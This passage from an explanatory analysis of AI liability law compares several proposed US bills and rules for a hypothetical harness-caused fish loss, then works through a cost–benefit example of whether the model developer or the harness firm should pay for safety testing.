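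Several federal proposals could also block state laws like the Future of Life Institute's two bills. The Senate negotiators' bill would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some. A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A state could argue that a law about paying for injuries does not regulate development, but that would be harder to argue for the ARCH Act, which expressly makes developing a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity.

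### Who would pay for the fish

The table applies each rule to the $10 million loss, first with the hosted model and then with an open-weight one. It shows what each rule would add to ordinary negligence law, under which the harness firm and the customer could owe up to the $2.1 million they have.

| Rule | Who pays if the model is hosted | What changes with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence law alone | Harness firm and customer; developer only if it was careless and this kind of accident was foreseeable | The developer can argue only about its care before release, since it could not monitor use afterwards |
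| ARCH Act | Nobody, because the loss is too small | Nothing |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developer, harness firm or customer, if the model was defective and their conduct helped cause the loss | Little; the developer remains responsible for changes it should have expected |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer if the model was defective; harness firm if its own system was | The harness firm or customer may have to pay in place of a developer that is insolvent or out of reach |
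| Testing duty based on control | No rule on payment; a skipped test could help prove the harness firm's negligence | The firm has more to test, because the developer can no longer step in |
| Drug-style rule | Developer only if it promoted the use, or knew of it and did not warn | The developer learns of risky uses later and can only warn publicly |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer of whoever is liable, up to the limit | Harder to enforce against people who build harnesses privately |
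| CLAIM Act draft | Developer, even if it was careful | Probably the same, if "developer" includes whoever released the weights |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developer, if its safeguards were inadequate and it should have known of the danger | The argument moves to whether users could easily remove the safeguards |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill and Anthropic's draft | Nobody, because both concern catastrophes | Nothing |

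The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, has an unusual rule for models whose developers cannot be made to pay. If the harness firm had used an open-weight model from a foreign company that ignored American courts, the firm, or even the customer, could be liable for everything the developer would have owed. They could try to recover the money from the developer, but they probably could not reach a developer that the owner could not reach. A harness firm would therefore have a reason to prefer models from developers with money and an office in the United States. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to accept legal papers.

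If the weights were open, the developer also could not cut off the harness firm's access to the model after hearing about the fish. Only the firm, its customers or a court could stop the program.

### What testing is worth

Liability rules also affect who tests. Take a larger danger than the fish, a $200 million loss with a 3% chance of happening. The expected loss is

0.03 × $200 million = $6 million

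The developer can spend $2 million on tests that cut the chance by two-thirds. The harness firm can spend $0.3 million on tests that cut it in half.

| Who tests | Cost of testing | Remaining chance | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 3% | $6 million | $6 million |
| Developer only | $2 million | 1% | $2 million | $4 million |
| Harness firm only | $0.3 million | 1.5% | $3 million | $3.3 million |
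| Both | $2.3 million | 0.5% | $1 million | $3.3 million |

If only the developer tests, it spends $2 million and prevents $4 million of expected losses. If the harness firm has already tested, the developer's testing prevents only another $2 million, so it just breaks even. The harness firm's testing is worthwhile either way, because it prevents $3 million of expected losses on its own and $1 million after the developer has tested. With these numbers, requiring only the developer to test would cost society $0.7 million more than requiring only the harness firm to test.

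A rule that makes the developer liable for the whole loss could still lead to the cheaper result, because the developer could pay the harness firm $0.3 million to run the tests and save far more. This works if the developer knows who the harness builders are and can check their tests, which is much easier with a hosted model.

The break-even result depends heavily on there being only one harness. The developer pays for its tests once, while every harness firm must test its own product. Suppose ten firms build on the model, each harness carries the same 3% risk, and the developer's tests reduce all ten risks equally. The total cost would then be $33 million if only the harness firms tested, $22 million if only the developer did, and $15 million if both did. The developer's tests would be well worth having, though in reality they would probably help less with some harnesses than with others,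 because different harnesses draw out different abilities.

The calculation also assumes that each company's tests remove the same share of the risk whether or not the other company has tested. If the harness firm found only problems that the developer's tests would also have found, doing both would leave a 1% chance, and adding the developer's tests to the firm's would prevent only $1 million of losses. If the two sets of tests overlapped as little as possible, doing both would remove the risk entirely, and adding the developer's tests would prevent $3 million of losses.

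The 3% is also a guess, and for a capability nobody has measured it could be wrong by a factor of ten. The size of the loss matters just as much. If the chance were still 3% but the fish at risk were worth $10 million, the harness firm's tests would prevent only $150,000 of expected losses and would cost $300,000. The developer's tests would prevent $200,000 per harness if nobody else tested, so there would have to be at least ten such harnesses for the prevented losses to cover the cost of the tests.

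Finally, the table shows society's losses, but a harness firm with $2 million cannot lose $200 million. Its own expected loss is at most $60,000, and testing would reduce that by only $30,000. Liability alone would therefore not lead it to spend $300,000 on tests, even though they would reduce society's expected loss by $3 million. A legal duty to test could change its decision. So could compulsory insurance for the full loss, because a premium equal to the expected loss would fall from $6 million to $3 million if the firm tested. But a firm with $2 million could not afford either premium, so it could not sell the harness unless someone else paid for the insurance.
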